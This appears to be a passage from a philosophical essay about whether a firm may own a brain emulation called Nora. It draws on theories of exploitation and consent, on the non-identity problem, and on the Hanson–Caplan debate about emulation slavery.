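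The theory also takes the parties' starting situation as given. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a traveler sells her phone cheaply because a burglar has emptied her hotel room, and the bargaining solution reflects her desperation. If the firm wrongly stops Nora from moving to another host, it can't use her weak position to show that its terms are fair.

John Roemer proposed a test for exploitation in 1982 that doesn't require a value for never existing. A group is exploited if withdrawing with certain assets would make it better off and the other side worse off. Feudal serfs count as exploited because they would have gained by leaving with their own land and labor and no longer paying the lord. If Nora left with her file and her skills, she would be $40 a day better off and the firm $40 a day worse off. But the firm will say that the file belongs to it, and without the file there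 is no Nora to withdraw. So Nora counts as exploited under Roemer's test only if we already think she is entitled to her own file.

### The nonworseness claim

The firm has a more direct defense. It was free to leave Nora's scan in storage, and it did something better for her instead. Wertheimer called the principle behind this defense the nonworseness claim. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, states it with three conditions: exploiting someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them if the deal benefits both sides, is voluntary and doesn't hurt anyone else. Applied to Nora, with the firm's freedom not to deal made explicit, the argument is:

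1. The firm may leave Nora's scan in storage.
2. Running her as property is better for both Nora and the firm than leaving the scan in storage.
3. Nora and the firm both agree to it.
4. It harms nobody else.
5. If all this is true, running her as property can't be morally worse than leaving the scan in storage.
6. So running her as property isn't morally worse than leaving the scan in storage.

The firm needs another step to conclude that owning Nora is permissible. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, calls it Worse to Do Wrong: if one option is wrong and another is permissible, you ought to choose the permissible one. If owning her were wrong, the firm ought to have left her in storage instead. But by step 6 that would have been no better, so owning her isn't wrong.

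Matt Zwolinski has used the nonworseness claim to defend people whom others call exploiters. After a hurricane, we don't blame someone who stays at home, so it is odd to blame someone who drives in with generators and sells them at inflated prices to willing buyers. Likewise, a company that runs a sweatshop in a poor country does something for its workers, unlike a company that never goes there. *Exploitation, Social Justice*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes the economist Joan Robinson's remark that the misery of being exploited is nothing compared with that of not being exploited at all.

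Robinson's remark is true of many unemployed workers, but it can't be true of Nora before she runs, because nobody suffers from not being started. The same post points out that the claim can also lead to a harsher conclusion, that neglect is worse than we thought. We might well come to blame the people who stayed at home after the hurricane, but it is much harder to blame a firm for every scan it doesn't run.

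Steps 1 and 3 also aren't true at the same time. By the time Nora can agree, the firm has started her and may no longer be free to stop. It is relying on a freedom it had before it started her and an agreement she signed afterward.

The claim fits another case better. Suppose Nora has been running for a year on a host's machines when the host goes bankrupt, and its administrator will switch everything off at midnight. Only one other company can take her file in time, and it will run her if she agrees to be its property. Like the tug, this company did not cause the emergency. Here Nora already exists, can agree, and gains by agreeing. If the company is free to turn her away, then the first three steps are true and the nonworseness claim has to be answered.

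### Horton on deals that cost nothing

In *The Exploitation Problem*, Horton (2019) asks whether we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. In the case Muñoz discusses, Bob needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight. You offer him the money only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, with no breaks. The offer seems wrong, but Bob would eagerly accept it, and you seem to be free to keep your $1,000.

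Horton denies that you are free to keep it. Bob's labor is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could give him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. It is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when you can do so without making anyone worse off or breaching any other moral constraint. It is therefore wrong either to exploit Bob or to turn him away.

The company that finds stranded Nora is in the same position, because it could run her for $60 a day and lose nothing. On Horton's view it isn't free to turn her away, so step 1 fails. Muñoz objects that breaking even isn't always possible. If the law forbade emulations to pay for their own computing, the company's only options might be to own her, run her at its own expense or let her stop running. Owning her for profit would still look like exploitation, but Horton's principle wouldn't require the company to help.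 Muñoz's own example is Hong Kong's treatment of foreign domestic workers, where it is very unclear what breaking even would mean for the government.

Horton's principle is about sparing people harm. Leaving a scan in storage harms nobody, so the principle doesn't require anyone to start Nora, and it doesn't refute the original firm's claim that it was free not to create her.

### Duties that arise only if one acts

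Parfit answered that some duties depend on what else we choose to do. You may refuse to save a stranger's arms if doing so would require a great sacrifice. But if you decide to help, and could save both arms as easily as one, it would be wrong to save only one, even though the stranger prefers one arm to none. In the same way, a couple needn't have a child, but if they have one it ought to be free. Wertheimer says similarly that nobody is obliged to marry, but spouses ought to share the burdens fairly, and one who does too much of the housework has a complaint even if she prefers the marriage to being single. His reason, which Rendall quotes, is that creating a surplus gives rise to "a new moral feature", fairness.

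Horton had defended a duty of this kind in 2017. In his example, two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You could save one or both, and either way you would lose both arms. You may save neither, but if you are willing to lose your arms, you must save both. However, Horton says that this duty doesn't solve the problem of exploitation, so he gave a different answer for Bob.

Johann Frick applied the idea to creating people in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020). He compares having a child to making a promise. You have strong reason to keep any promise you make, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Likewise, our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existing. We have no duty to create happy people, but if we create someone, we have reason to see that the person does well. On this view, the firm may leave Nora's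 scan in storage forever, but if it runs her, it owes her the same treatment as any person it creates.

A defender of the nonworseness claim will ask whether the firm should then have left Nora in storage. Saying yes is uncomfortable in the cases of Bob and stranded Nora, because it means preferring that Bob go blind or that Nora stop at midnight. It is much easier before the original firm starts Nora. If a firm is determined to own whomever it runs, we can tell it to leave the scan alone, and no one will suffer, although people who accept the total view will count the missing life as a loss.

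Muñoz thinks we needn't say yes in any of these cases, because Worse to Do Wrong is false. Whether an option is permissible depends on the reasons for it and on your prerogatives, which permit you to avoid personal sacrifices. You have a prerogative to keep your arms. But once you are going to lose them anyway, you have no prerogative to save one child instead of two. So it can be wrong to save only one, even though it isn't true that you should have saved neither.

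Muñoz holds that this also solves the problem of exploitation, but the solution applies less clearly to Nora than to the building case. Saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, while freeing Nora costs the firm $14,600 a year compared with owning her. The firm may claim a prerogative to avoid that cost. We would have to reply that losing the profits of owning someone doesn't excuse owning her, and we can't defend that reply without knowing what is wrong with ownership apart from the price.

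### Disrespect and domination

Sample thinks exploitation is wrong because it is disrespectful. She lists three ways of failing to respect a person's value: neglecting what the person needs for her wellbeing, taking advantage of an injustice she has suffered, and treating as a commodity something about her that shouldn't be one. The firm supplies the computing that Nora needs, but it also trades in the whole of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sample later accepts that treating someone as a commodity isn't enough by itself for exploitation, and thinks it often results from the person already being vulnerable. So to show that the firm exploits Nora, Sample would probably have to argue that people need to be able to leave, or that the firm did Nora an injustice when it locked her in.

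Nicholas Vrousalis, whose definition of vulnerability helped describe Nora's dependence on the firm, instead treats exploitation as a form of domination. Vrousalis (2017), *Exploitation*, separates theories based on freedom, like his own, from those based on respect and those concerned with harm and mutual benefit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes his view, one person dominates another by getting her to treat his power over her as her reason for doing what he wants, and exploits her if he does this to enrich himself. The firm does this when Nora works because it can stop running her. Vrousalis doesn't think the terms must also be unfair for this to count as exploitation.

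Richard Arneson objects that profiting from someone's weakness is wrong only if the terms are also unfair. A man who sells sandwiches at an ordinary price profits from his customers' hunger and does nothing wrong. But his customers can buy lunch elsewhere. If he could lock them in and alter their memory of the menu, we would worry about him even if his prices were very good.

A firm might sincerely believe that emulations aren't people and that it therefore can't be taking advantage of Nora. Benjamin Ferguson thinks that exploiters must believe, or at least ought to have believed, that their gains wrong the other person. A sincere belief doesn't automatically excuse the firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats slaveholders' belief in a natural hierarchy of races as negligent because they had plenty of evidence against it, and a firm that talks to Nora every day also has evidence against its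 belief.

### A generous owner

Suppose an owner takes only $1 of the $40 and lets Nora keep $39. He treats her kindly, but he can still stop, copy or alter her whenever he likes, and she can't leave.

By Wertheimer's test, the price is almost fair, since Nora pays $61 a day for a service worth $60. He could add that hosts in a competitive market would also have to let customers leave, or they would lose them to rivals. But then the right to leave is one more thing with a price. If Nora cared little about it, a discount of a few dollars a day would make up for not having it. An equal split doesn't rule out ownership either, since an owner can hand over $20 a day and still be an owner.

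On Vrousalis's view, by contrast, even this owner exploits Nora if his power over her is why she hands over the dollar. If he took nothing, he would not be exploiting her, but he could still dominate her, so the more basic complaint is about his power. Sample can object to the generous owner if people need to be able to leave.

Horton's principle leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. The owner could run Nora for $60 a day and let her leave whenever she liked, and he would be no worse off than if he had never dealt with her. So if being unable to leave is a significant harm, he must let her leave. Frick's idea explains when a creator's duties begin, but we also need to know whether those duties include granting freedom. Parfit answers that question with his remark that a couple who have a child should have a free one.

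An owner who didn't want the power would lose nothing by giving it up, so it is fair to ask why he keeps it. He might say that Nora could be dangerous or might leave without paying, but a contract could address both worries without making her his property.

### When an exploited person has agreed

Zwolinski (2018), in *Exploitation and Consent*, argues that an exchange can be exploitative without any defect in consent. For example, when the container ship *Rena* ran aground off New Zealand in 2011, the salvage company Svitzer urgently needed a small tanker to pump out its oil. Only one suitable tanker was available, and Svitzer hired it under protest for $200,000 a day. Sullivan (2015), in *Svitzer Salvage v Z Energy Limited and Another [2013] NZHC 2585*, reports that the vessel was unlikely to have fetched more than $30,000 in its ordinary trade.

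The High Court rejected Svitzer's claim of duress under contract law, finding that the tanker's owner hadn't applied illegitimate pressure. It left the question of whether the price was unfair under maritime law for a full trial. Lennox-King explains that courts mainly examine the quality of a person's consent under contract law, but also consider the fairness of the terms under salvage law. Under the international Salvage Convention of 1989, a court may change or annul a contract if someone agreed to inequitable terms because of danger, or if the payment is far too large for the service.

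If stranded Nora objects only to the price, the remedy would be the one the court used in 1903. Her agreement to move to the new company's machines would stand, and a court would cut the charge to $60 a day plus a reasonable reward for the rescue. Voiding her consent to the move itself would be perverse, since it would make the company's rescue an intrusion. But a court can't reduce ownership to a reasonable amount, so it has to strike out that term, and for this it needs an objection like Mill's to selling oneself or Vrousalis's to the owner's power.

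Horton's and Vrousalis's theories give more reason to doubt her consent. If Horton is right that the company must host her when this costs it nothing, then by saying "sign or go dark" it threatens to withhold something it owes her. That makes its proposal a threat on the moral baseline, so her consent is probably invalid, besides being given for very little in return. If Vrousalis is right, she signs because of the company's power over her, which is at least a reason to suspect that she didn't decide freely. Sample's complaint doesn't depend on a flaw in her consent, because a company can treat Nora with disrespect even if she signs willingly and with full understanding.

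Ferguson (2025) argues in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* that in many standard cases of exploitation, there is good reason to think the exploited person's consent is valid. If valid consent makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong, many of these cases aren't wrong, which would help the company. Anyone who wants to resist this conclusion for stranded Nora must either find a defect in her consent or show that some acts are wrong despite valid consent. Nora's original firm can't use the argument so easily, because it was itself threatening to stop her.

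Even if a bargain is wrong, a government may have reason to allow it. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, suggests that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good, and a ban that caused the company to let Nora be shut down would be a poor way to protect her. But Wertheimer points out that when a rescuer has a monopoly, forbidding an exorbitant price may lead him to accept a reasonable one. If the law forbade ownership and capped the fee at $80, the company would still make a $20 profit each day by taking her in, and it would make nothing by leaving her on the bankrupt host's machines.

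## Whether the created person can waive the wrong: the argument since 1984

A firm that can't rely on anything Nora signed may still hope to rely on what she says later. Suppose that after three years as its property, Nora tells a journalist she is glad the firm ran her. The firm will argue that if it violated a right of hers by creating her to be owned, she could waive that right and now seems to have done so.

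### A letter to The Times

Parfit made an argument of this kind in section 124 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. His mother had been 14 when she had him. He admitted that they had struggled when he was small, but he now enjoyed his life and found it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never been born.

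Parfit uses the letter against people who say that such a mother violates her child's right to a good start in life. He compares the case to that of a man who proposes marriage and is accepted. His wife doesn't violate his right to privacy by living with him, because he is glad that she does and waives the right for her. The letter writer is also glad that his mother acted as she did, so he could waive his right, which would undermine the objection other people make on his behalf. Parfit still thinks his mother should have waited, because she could have given some other child a better start, not because of anything she did to this one.

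The comparison with marriage obscures a difference in timing. The man who proposes gives up his privacy before anyone intrudes on it, so there is never a violation. The letter writer gives approval decades after the event. If a burglary victim lets the burglar keep the television, the burglar may no longer have to return it, but he still committed a burglary. We would usually call this forgiveness. To clear the mother completely, Parfit must also claim that approval can retroactively make permissible an act that wasn't permissible at the time.

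Parfit concedes that the argument has limits. He considers a policy that would give people centuries from now a lower quality of life than some earlier and some later generations. He says we can't assume that all of these people would waive their rights, so those rights may count against the policy. This should worry a firm that plans to run a thousand Noras. If asked on the first morning whether they waive their rights, copies from the same scan would probably give the same answer, but years of different work would change them, and each copy can waive only her own rights.

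### The unconscious patient

Boonin, who accepts that creating people in such cases isn't wrong, defended the waiver argument in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014). The obvious objection is that nobody can ask a child for consent before it exists. Magnusson's *Children's rights and the non-identity problem* (2019) sets out Boonin's answer and then attacks it. Boonin compares the child to an unconscious patient, whom surgeons may operate on to save her life even though they can't ask her. He sees two possible reasons why they may. The patient would have agreed if she had been able to (hypothetical consent), or she will agree when she wakes up (subsequent consent). He thinks we can say the same about a child born into bad conditions, who would have chosen that life over none and will probably approve later.

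The firm can rely more on hypothetical consent than parents can, because it has a detailed scan of the source person's brain and may have spent an afternoon talking to her, while parents know very little about their future child.

But the surgical comparison doesn't justify the firm's claim to own Nora. Suppose a surgeon privately decides to save an unconscious woman only if he can have her house. She would have agreed if asked, because she would rather be homeless than dead. When she wakes up, she may owe him a fee, but not the house. We presume that she consents to the operation, not to the highest price he could have extracted for it. So even if the firm could presume that Nora would want to run, it couldn't presume that it owned her.

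Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, doubt that hypothetical consent is ever enough to make a wrongful act permissible. If someone redecorates your living room while you are unreachable in the Himalayas, they violate your rights, even if they do it to your taste and you would have agreed. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to save his life even if the owner has put up a sign forbidding it, so the owner's likely agreement isn't what makes the break-in permissible. They think the surgeon wrongs nobody because she acts on her patient's behalf. If she operated on unconscious patients to practice her skills for profit, she might wrong them even if the operation did them good. Nora's firm resembles this second surgeon because it runs her for the $14,600 a year.

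### Nobody there to ask

Magnusson objects mainly that hypothetical consent makes no sense before someone exists. An unconscious patient already has an interest in going on living, so we can ask what she would have chosen at the moment of the operation. Before conception, nobody has an interest in being conceived, and nobody is deprived if conception never happens. When we imagine a possible child who prefers a hard life to none, we attribute to it an interest that only existing people have.

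That is convincing if Nora is someone new, but less so if she is the source person, who may have badly wanted to wake up as an emulation. In that case, leaving her scan in storage is more like leaving a patient unconscious than like not having a child, and her likely wishes do matter. The same is true if she has run for a year and is now paused on a disk. In both cases the firm may be able to say that she would have wanted it to start her, which would put it in the same position as the surgeon who wants the house.

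### Whether never existing can be a threat

Magnusson argues that even if a possible person could prefer existing, that person's imagined consent would be worthless, because the choice would be between a life in which others violate their rights and no life at all. A robber who makes people choose between their money and their life doesn't acquire a right to the money they hand over. Hurley and Weinberg put the same objection as a robber's demand: "Your life with a serious disability or your life!" Magnusson finds a similar argument in Jeffrey Reiman's *Being Fair to Future People* (2007), and Hurley and Weinberg credit Kavka with noticing that an agreement people would make under coercive circumstances needn't be fair.

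The comparison with a robber is shaky because a robber threatens to take a life from someone who has one, while a firm that leaves a scan in storage takes nothing from anyone. Magnusson himself insists on this when he denies that possible people have an interest in existing. He could answer with a dilemma. If never existing is no loss, hypothetical consent serves no interest, and if it is a loss, anyone who consents to avoid it does so under duress.

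However, the second half of the dilemma doesn't follow. An alternative can be terrible without being a threat, as death is for a patient who needs surgery. On the moral baseline, which compares a proposal with what the parties owe each other, the firm threatens a possible Nora only if it owes her existence. Hardly anyone thinks we owe existence to every possible person, or to every scan on a shelf. So if we insist on imagining Nora bargaining before she exists, the firm is less like a robber than like the tug captain who wanted £1,000 for a rope. We may still refuse to hold her to the bargain, but we would have to show that its terms were unfair, and calling it duress doesn't show that.

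Boonin also resists the comparison because a robber creates his victim's bad options, whereas parents often don't. If a child has a serious genetic disorder, the disorder limits its life, and the parents merely have the child. Magnusson replies that it is enough that the parents could foresee the result. Someone who promises to paint a friend's house, knowing that his weak heart won't let him, wrongs the friend even though he isn't to blame for his heart.

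Whoever is right about parents, the firm can't use Boonin's defense, because no disorder prevents Nora from being free. Her situation is closer to another of Magnusson's examples, in which a surgeon deliberately crashes into a driver so that he can operate on her. The crash traps her arm, and amputation is now her best option. But the surgeon can't defend the amputation on that ground, because he is the reason she has no better option. The cases differ in that the driver had two good arms before the crash, while Nora had nothing before the firm started her. But the firm chose to start her in a condition in which she couldn't leave, so it can't call that condition her bad luck.

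A better objection to the waiver doesn't treat never existing as a threat. Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect* (2008), points out that a person with a right normally faces three possible outcomes. She can keep the right and have it respected, keep it and complain when it isn't, or waive it. Many people would like the right respected but would rather waive it than spend time complaining, so whoever owes them something can get a waiver just by making clear that he will never deliver. Velleman thinks a waiver obtained this way is invalid. For example, if a landlord convinces a departing tenant that she will never see her $900 deposit again, and she finally tells him to forget about it, he still owes her the money.

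Velleman is more cautious about the 14-year-old's child. The mother didn't take a good start away from this child, who could never have had one, so he says only that the child's waiver is less voluntary than usual and that its validity is questionable. Nora's case doesn't need such caution, because the firm could let her go now. It refuses, and then presents her unwillingness to spend her life protesting as permission.

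### Approval that the maker can arrange

Subsequent consent looks more promising for the firm, since Nora did say that she was glad. But Magnusson asks what a patient's later approval contributes even to the case for surgery. If she wakes up and objects to the operation on religious grounds, it was still permissible, because the surgeon had reasonably assumed that she would want to live. And if her objection can't make the operation wrong, it is hard to see how her approval could have made it right. The surgeon's justification was a reasonable belief about what she would have chosen at the time, which is again hypothetical consent.

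Someone might reply that only the reasonable expectation of approval matters, not the approval itself. Magnusson answers with the example of a cult that finds a man unconscious and brainwashes him into joining. The members can be quite sure that he will approve afterwards, because the brainwashing makes people approve. The proposed principle implies that they acted permissibly, which is absurd.

A firm with access to Nora's mental states could edit them until she approved of being owned, which parents can't do to a newborn. It could also get an approving Nora without editing anyone. Suppose small differences in her first weeks give each copy an independent one-in-five chance of coming to approve. If the firm starts ten copies, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The firm then introduces the journalist to one that approves and stops the rest. She is sincere, and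 nobody has tampered with her mind. But the journalist learns very little from her approval, because the firm would very probably have had an approving copy to show even though most copies of Nora object to being owned. The firm must also justify stopping the other copies.

Brainwashing corrupts a person's judgment, which is a natural reason to discount the consent it produces. Magnusson argues that ordinary life corrupts judgment too. People tend to rate their lives too highly, favor whatever situation they are already in, and stop wanting what they can't get. When asked to compare their lives with never having existed, they think of everything they would have missed, although they would not have existed to miss it. Magnusson argues that parents who count on these biases take unfair advantage of the child, because the child's own existence predisposes it to forgive them.

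This goes too far if it means that we should disregard everyone who is glad to be alive. A woman can be glad that she learned the cello without believing that she would have suffered if she hadn't. Nora can likewise be glad of her work and her friends without imagining that she was once at risk of never having them. Magnusson says he is unsure whether such "undeluded gladness", as the philosopher David DeGrazia calls it, is rare.

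The biases are a more serious problem for anything Nora says about being owned. After three years, she may have stopped wanting to leave because she knows she can't. And if her owner controls what she reads and whom she meets, she may not know how emulations live when nobody owns them.

### Gold on the neighboring island

The surgeon prevents a harm, while the firm at most gives Nora a benefit. Seana Shiffrin argued in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) that this difference matters greatly when nobody has consented. Her article concerns lawsuits in which people seek damages for having been born in a bad condition. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* introduces the problem through the example of Jimmy, who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been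 born without. It is unclear whether anyone has harmed him, and so whether he is entitled to damages.

Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to give money to the people of a neighboring island. They are already comfortably off, and he can't communicate with them. He flies over and drops gold cubes worth $5 million each. He takes care not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold, admits that he is better off overall, and is in some ways glad it happened, though he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if asked. Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him and owes him something for the arm.

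Shiffrin thinks we may harm people without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but not just to make them better off than they already were. A doctor may break an unconscious woman's arm if that is the only way to save her life, but not if it is the only way to give her a superb memory, even if the memory would benefit her far more than the broken arm would harm her. Creating a person is like the second case, because nobody suffers if we don't do it. Shiffrin thinks parents are responsible for burdens they impose on someone who never agreed to them, though she doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong.

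The injured man in the gold case, like the letter writer, is glad about what happened and still seems to have a claim. He had a sound arm before the cube fell, while Nora had no freedom to lose, but Shiffrin doesn't think harm requires such a loss. On her account, roughly, a harmful condition is one that sets a person's life or circumstances against her will, and having an owner you can't leave fits that description well.

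Her principle may be too strict. Parents make children practice the piano, which many children hate, for a benefit the children could do without. We might allow an exception for people who act for the child's good, but it wouldn't cover a firm that acts for its own benefit.

Shiffrin also lists reasons for distrusting hypothetical consent to being created. Nobody suffers a great harm if we don't create the person, the burdens of a life can be severe, and the person can't escape them without great hardship. We also have to guess whether the person would consent without knowing anything about them. The firm can fairly say that the last reason doesn't apply to Nora, since it has her scan. But the difficulty of escape applies to her far more than to most people, because the firm has deliberately made it impossible for her to leave.

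### Starting a life and continuing one

When Nora says that she is glad to be alive, she may partly mean that she wants to keep going. Velleman thinks the phrase "a life worth living" has misled philosophers, because we ordinarily use it to ask whether a life is worth continuing. A man halfway through an important project has a reason to live long enough to finish it, since finishing will make his life as a whole better. But finishing may be valuable only because he has started. If he had never existed, there would have been no unfinished project, and that might not have mattered. So, Velleman writes, "we can hardly justify initiating a life" merely because there would be no immediate reason to end it.

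The philosopher David Benatar, whom Magnusson quotes, says that most people think life without a limb is well worth continuing, but most of them also think it better not to create someone who will lack a limb. Tim Bayne, another philosopher, suggests instead that if such a life is worth continuing, starting it may not be so bad. Magnusson doesn't try to settle this, and he thinks the objections to consent are a safer reply to Parfit.

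If Velleman is right, Nora's half-written novel and her friendships are excellent reasons not to stop her now, but they aren't reasons for having started her as property, because she had neither then. The firm might again appeal to the source person. If she had begun the novel before the scan and Nora is the same person, starting Nora would count as continuing a life, and the lower standard would apply. Even so, the novel wouldn't be a reason to own Nora, because she could finish it without an owner.

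Velleman also explains how someone can be glad to exist and still blame whoever created him. He argues that love depends on acquaintance. Before the birth, the 14-year-old can think of her baby only by description, and she has good reason not to have a baby who fits it. Afterwards she loves this particular child, whom she has held, but she can still regret having had a baby at 14. Likewise, the child is attached to his own existence, as almost everyone is, but he may also think that nobody should have a child in those circumstances.

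Parfit counts a life as worth living unless the person living it would regret having been born. Velleman finds this "rather cruel", since it relies on people's attachment to themselves, which may force them to be thankful for a kind of life they wouldn't wish on anyone. His objection also applies to the assumption that Nora has no reason to wish her life had never begun. She may well have none, but on his view that mostly reflects her attachment to herself and is little guide to whether the firm should have started her.

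Hurley and Weinberg note that Parfit accepts something similar. He says that if he were the girl's child, he could agree that it would have been better for her to wait, without having to regret that she had him. They ask why the child's gladness should cancel the judgment that she wronged him if, even for Parfit, it doesn't cancel the judgment that she should have waited. In an example they take from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a surgeon secretly gives a sleeping woman a better nose, and wrongs her even though she likes it.

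Parfit could answer that a person can waive a right because it belongs to them, whereas no one can waive the fact that an outcome is worse than it might have been. The letter writer's gladness might be his reason for waiving his right, but he would still have to waive it, since being glad isn't the same as giving up a right.

### What Nora gives up when she says she is glad

When Nora tells the journalist she is glad the firm ran her, she is comparing her life with no life. She could say the same thing the day after escaping. To find out what she thinks of the terms, the journalist should ask whether she would rather have spent the same three years with a right to leave. If she says yes, she is glad to exist but doesn't approve of being owned. If she says it would have made no difference, and the firm hasn't selected or altered her to say so, that is some evidence that ownership hasn't been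 as bad for her as we would expect.

But even sincere approval doesn't release the firm. A tenant can think his rent has always been fair and still decline to sign for another year. To release the firm, Nora would have to know what claims she has against it, tell the firm she is giving them up, and be able to refuse without fear of being stopped.

She might release the firm from claims about the past. In three years it has taken $43,800 of her earnings beyond her running costs, $36,500 more than it spent on starting her. If she freely tells the firm to keep the money, it no longer owes her any. She may also forgive it for having kept her. Neither act would show that the firm had been entitled to keep her, and neither would commit her to staying.

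The letter writer's childhood was over and his mother could no longer give him a better one, so he could only decide whether to complain about it. Nora, by contrast, has a new claim against the firm every day that it prevents her from leaving. Suppose she waives that claim each morning because she likes the work. If she can refuse to waive it the next morning, she has a right to leave, and the firm doesn't own her.

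The firm therefore needs a release that she can't take back. Mill's objection to selling oneself applies to such a release. So does Velleman's point about waivers, because she can't validly give up a freedom that the firm has already made clear she will never have. To get a valid waiver, the firm would first have to let her go, with her file and enough money to pay another host, and then ask whether she wanted to come back. She might say yes if the work was good. The firm could then ask her to sign away her freedom for life, but she could ask what it was offering in return, and it could no longer offer her existence.

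## Brain emulations and the agreement of the person who was scanned, from 1994

Kavka's couple could not have asked their child anything before conceiving it, but a firm that plans to run Nora can at least ask the source person, who already has the memories and values Nora will wake up with. If the source person signs a contract on Monday and the firm scans her on Tuesday, Nora will remember signing. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson remarks that somebody would have to convince a new emulation that it is one, because it would remember being the human a moment earlier.

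So the firm, unlike any parent, can get an agreement from someone very like the person it is meant to bind. Writers on emulations have discussed such agreements since the 1990s, but they have mostly tried to predict what people would sign and have said much less about what a signature would justify.

### A lawyer considers a copy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a contract lawyer who has already become an emulation, which he then called an "upload". Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her painting, her spouse and her job, and the copy will start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, in which case she might agree if she thinks the copy would consider its life worth living. Since the copy could earn a lawyer's wages, she might agree even if it started in debt for the price of its brain and body.

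The lawyer decides whether the copy exists and what it owes, but she doesn't give anyone ownership of it. Hanson did worry about slavery. He wrote that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves, and he thought it might be "especially unwise" for a society to treat uploads as property. But his reason was that segregated groups are more likely to revolt than groups that live and trade together, which wouldn't protect a single docile emulation like Nora.

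Hanson also noticed that whoever pays for copies will choose whom to copy. Investors want their loans repaid, so they would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", including a willingness to work for very little. If a thousand lawyers refuse the investors' terms and one accepts, all the copies will be of her. Every emulated lawyer will then have come from someone who agreed, but her agreement isn't evidence of what lawyers in general would accept.

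### Workers who give the money back

Nick Bostrom took this further in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a discussion of what he calls voluntary slavery. He doubts that it matters much whether investors own working emulations or hire them, for two reasons. If wages fall to subsistence, a free worker has nothing left after paying for necessities, and neither does a slave whose owner pays for them. If regulation kept wages higher, investors would copy workers who were happy to give the surplus back. They might find fairly suitable workers just by searching the existing range of human characters.

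The first reason compares only incomes. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of these pages, one participant objects that most people who have ever lived were poor, but a typical poor person didn't live like a slave. A Nora who earns $60 a day and spends it all on computing has no more money left over than an owned Nora, but she can turn down a job, look for another host, or refuse to let anyone alter her mind.

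Bostrom's second reason is harder to answer, because his workers want to give the money away. Suppose the firm finds a source person so devoted to it that her emulation returns the whole $40 surplus every evening. If nobody has altered or deceived her, the gifts may well be her own free choice. But then the firm gets its $14,600 a year without owning her. Ownership would make a difference only if she someday wanted to keep the money or leave, and then she would no longer be a volunteer. So a firm that insists on the contract must think she might change her mind.

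### Hanson and Caplan on whether owners would bother

In *The Age of Em*, his book on a society of emulations, which he now called "ems", Hanson (2016) gives an economic reason for expecting little slavery. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of a thousand people compete for jobs and their makers have found a thousand useful ways to tweak them. Slavery would be possible, but low wages would remove most of the profit in it.

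That depends on how low wages go. Nora costs $60 a day to run, so within Hanson's range she might earn up to $240 a day, which would leave an owner $180 instead of $40. If her wage fell to $62, her owner would make $2 a day, and would lose money if guarding her cost more than that.

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan thought that owners would copy the most "robot-like" people and drive them with threats, and the two economists argued about it on their blogs in June and July 2016. Caplan eventually gave five reasons for thinking that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves:

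1. Most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them.
2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in.
3. Apart from morality and law, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is imperfect information about their ability, especially when owners can select docile people.
4. Copying would supply the information. An owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and demand the same of all the others under threat of pain.
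5. Human control would last, because treating emulations well would cost more as their economy grew, and docile workers wouldn't organize a rebellion.

Much of the dispute was about whether fear makes people productive. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he had never claimed emulations wouldn't be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. He argued that threats of pain seem useful mainly for routine physical work, and that they don't motivate the few hundred most productive people alive, who are his best analogy for emulations. Caplan (2016) replied that the research behind this view studies workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit and still built him a bomb quickly. He added that Soviet and Nazi camps were unproductive because they existed mainly to crush enemies.

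Caplan also argues that slaveholders so often offered rewards because they didn't know what their slaves could do. An owner without that knowledge will set some quotas too high and punish people pointlessly. If he threatens to execute everyone below the ninetieth percentile, for example, he has to kill nine-tenths of his workforce. An owner of copies would know what was achievable, but only if the jobs were similar and stayed that way. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, points out that a human who checked on very fast emulations once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the emulations' time.

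Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about docility. Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend resources on frightening them. Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, answers that docility would matter that much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, which would be a reason to prefer free workers. And docile people may be bad at jobs that need initiative or persuasion.

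The historical evidence doesn't settle this either. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, reviewed the economic literature and reported that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economist Bradley Hansen objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that some of the review was wrong. Slaves made up at least a quarter of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina, so the 10% figure fits the whole United States much better than the South.

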